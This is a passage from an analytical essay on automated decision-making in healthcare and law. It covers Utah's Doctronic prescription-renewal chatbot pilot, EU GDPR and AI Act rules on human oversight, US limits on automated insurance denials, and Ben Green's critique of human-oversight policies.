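Dividing cases by confidence would work badly for the choice between treatments A and B. A program might calculate with high confidence that A gives the better chance of survival, and so keep the case of the singer for whom survival isn't the only consideration. It would need to hand over cases in which patients' values could change the answer, however high its confidence about the facts.

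### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone further than any of these trials toward letting a machine act without a doctor. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The chatbot can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A renewal works as follows:

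1. The patient proves who she is and photographs the label or bottle.
2. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests she should have had.
4. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it sends the prescription to her pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. She or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

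The agreement removes the doctor's check in stages.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Phase 1 is level 5 on the scale of automation, and phase 2 is level 7. In phase 3, most renewals would happen without a doctor seeing them.

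On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had heard about the agreement only after patients could use the system. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, since a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new drug interaction. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the Associated Press the example of blood thinners, which were on the pilot's drug list and become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

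The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor still approved every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. The first point answered the fear of immediate harm well, but it applied only to phase 1, and the board objected mainly to what would come after it.

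Doctronic bases its case on the harm people suffer when they run out of medicine. Its proposal describes a shortage of primary care doctors in most Utah counties and argues that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks every patient about side effects could be more careful than doctors are now, and it should be compared with what doctors do rather than what they ought to do. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made a similar comparison in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) when it considered whether to require the chatbot to have access to patients' existing medical records.

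Each side accused the other of economic motives. The board wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden patient safety. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, attributed much of the resistance to health workers' fears for their jobs. Either may be right about the other's motives, but that doesn't settle whether a patient on blood thinners is safe.

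The state published results for the first five months in May. They cover a small number of patients. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* give the percentages, which work out as follows for every 100 requests:

- The chatbot recommended renewal in 72. The reviewing doctor agreed in about 66 of these and wanted more information in the other 6 or so.
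- It passed 28 to a doctor. The doctor thought this was right in about 19 and overcautious in about 9.

A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. At least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of all the recommended renewals. That figure is lenient, as was counting Watson's amber treatments as agreement. Because the second doctor saw only the cases where the first had objected, the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

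The larger problem is that the doctors relied on information the chatbot collected. If it failed to ask about black stools, a sign of bleeding, the doctor reading its notes might also approve the blood thinner, and the case would count as agreement. The American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone could not show that the system was safe. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since arranged an independent evaluation. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits yet.

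Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase 1. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check 10% of cases in phase 2, but the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal in that phase. This matters because a 10% sample could easily miss an uncommon mistake. Smaller changes had already followed the criticism, and the state had removed at least one drug, a treatment for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

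In later phases, a Doctronic doctor will still be listed as the prescriber on each prescription, according to Drug Topics (2026), even though the chatbot will have made the decision. The agreement protects these doctors from state disciplinary action for being listed. An expert quoted in Drug Topics says the company has accepted liability. As under Champagne and Tonkens's proposal, an injured patient would know whom to pursue, but a doctor who never saw the case would have had no chance to prevent the injury. In *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about accountability for injuries, and the state later reported changes to the terms to clarify liability.

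Utah is expanding its experiment before the final results are in. By October 2026 it had pilots with three other companies, and two large health systems had joined (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). In slides titled *Healthcare AI* (State of Utah), officials asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals.

### Where the law separates advising from deciding

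Utah needed a special agreement because state law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. European law has a more general rule in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. Decisions that use health data face stricter conditions.

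Whether the law applies then depends on the word "solely", because a company could put an employee between the machine and the customer and claim that the employee decides. The EU's highest court ruled on a similar case in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores, while banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that otherwise nobody would owe the customer an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker.

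Under the ruling, a machine that officially only advises counts as a decision-maker because of how people use it. Friedman and Kahn had made the same argument about APACHE. The ruling does not specify how often a lender must depart from the score before the lender no longer "draws strongly" on it, and the court has not settled what the ruling means for an oncologist who nearly always follows a program.

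The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not forbid high-risk systems to decide alone, but Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, although awareness may not help much if they lack the time or a reason to check. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

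These duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Several US states have limited how health insurers use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified professional, not software, to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas passed a law in 2025 that bars insurers from using automated systems to make such denials, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial personally.

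California's rule lets insurers approve care automatically. This makes sense because a wrong refusal can harm the patient's health, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. The chatbot in Utah also approves on its own and leaves refusals to a doctor, but this protects patients less because a wrong approval there can injure them.

Requiring a person to sign off on a decision can also add almost no scrutiny. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system was a way to speed up payment for routine procedures. If the figure is right, doctors were formally responsible for every refusal but did not have time to read the patients' records.

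### Green's criticism of human oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people seem unable to do what the policies ask. They often fail to notice an algorithm's mistakes, and when they overrule it they often make the result worse. As a result, he argued, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool that nobody would trust to decide alone by pointing to the official who checks it. When something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the agency and the vendor.

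Practical conditions add to the problem. Hindi (2025) observed in *Green* that overseers often have many cases to review and little time.

One reply to Green is that people sometimes catch the mistakes that matter. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had shown staff wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They could see other information about the families, while the doctors checking Utah's chatbot mostly can't see other information about the patients. The study weakens the first step of Green's argument but does not refute it. It shows that oversight can work in good conditions, but many of the policies Green examined did nothing to provide them.

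Another reply is that accuracy isn't the only reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other reasons, such as explaining a decision, treating the person affected with respect, and slowing the process down. They agree with Green that just adding a human often fails, and want lawmakers to specify what the human is for. A patient who contests a refusal may be owed a hearing from someone who can understand her situation, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This argument doesn't justify having someone sign the refusal after 1.2 seconds, because that gives her no real hearing.

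Green would require institutions to justify using an algorithm instead of relying on the individual overseer. Before using one, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and give evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would then review the case and could reject it. Utah has done part of this, since phase 1 compares the chatbot with doctors before the state lets it act alone. But the medical board learned of the pilot from the news, and Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that the state should have demanded data on renewals before the launch rather than after.
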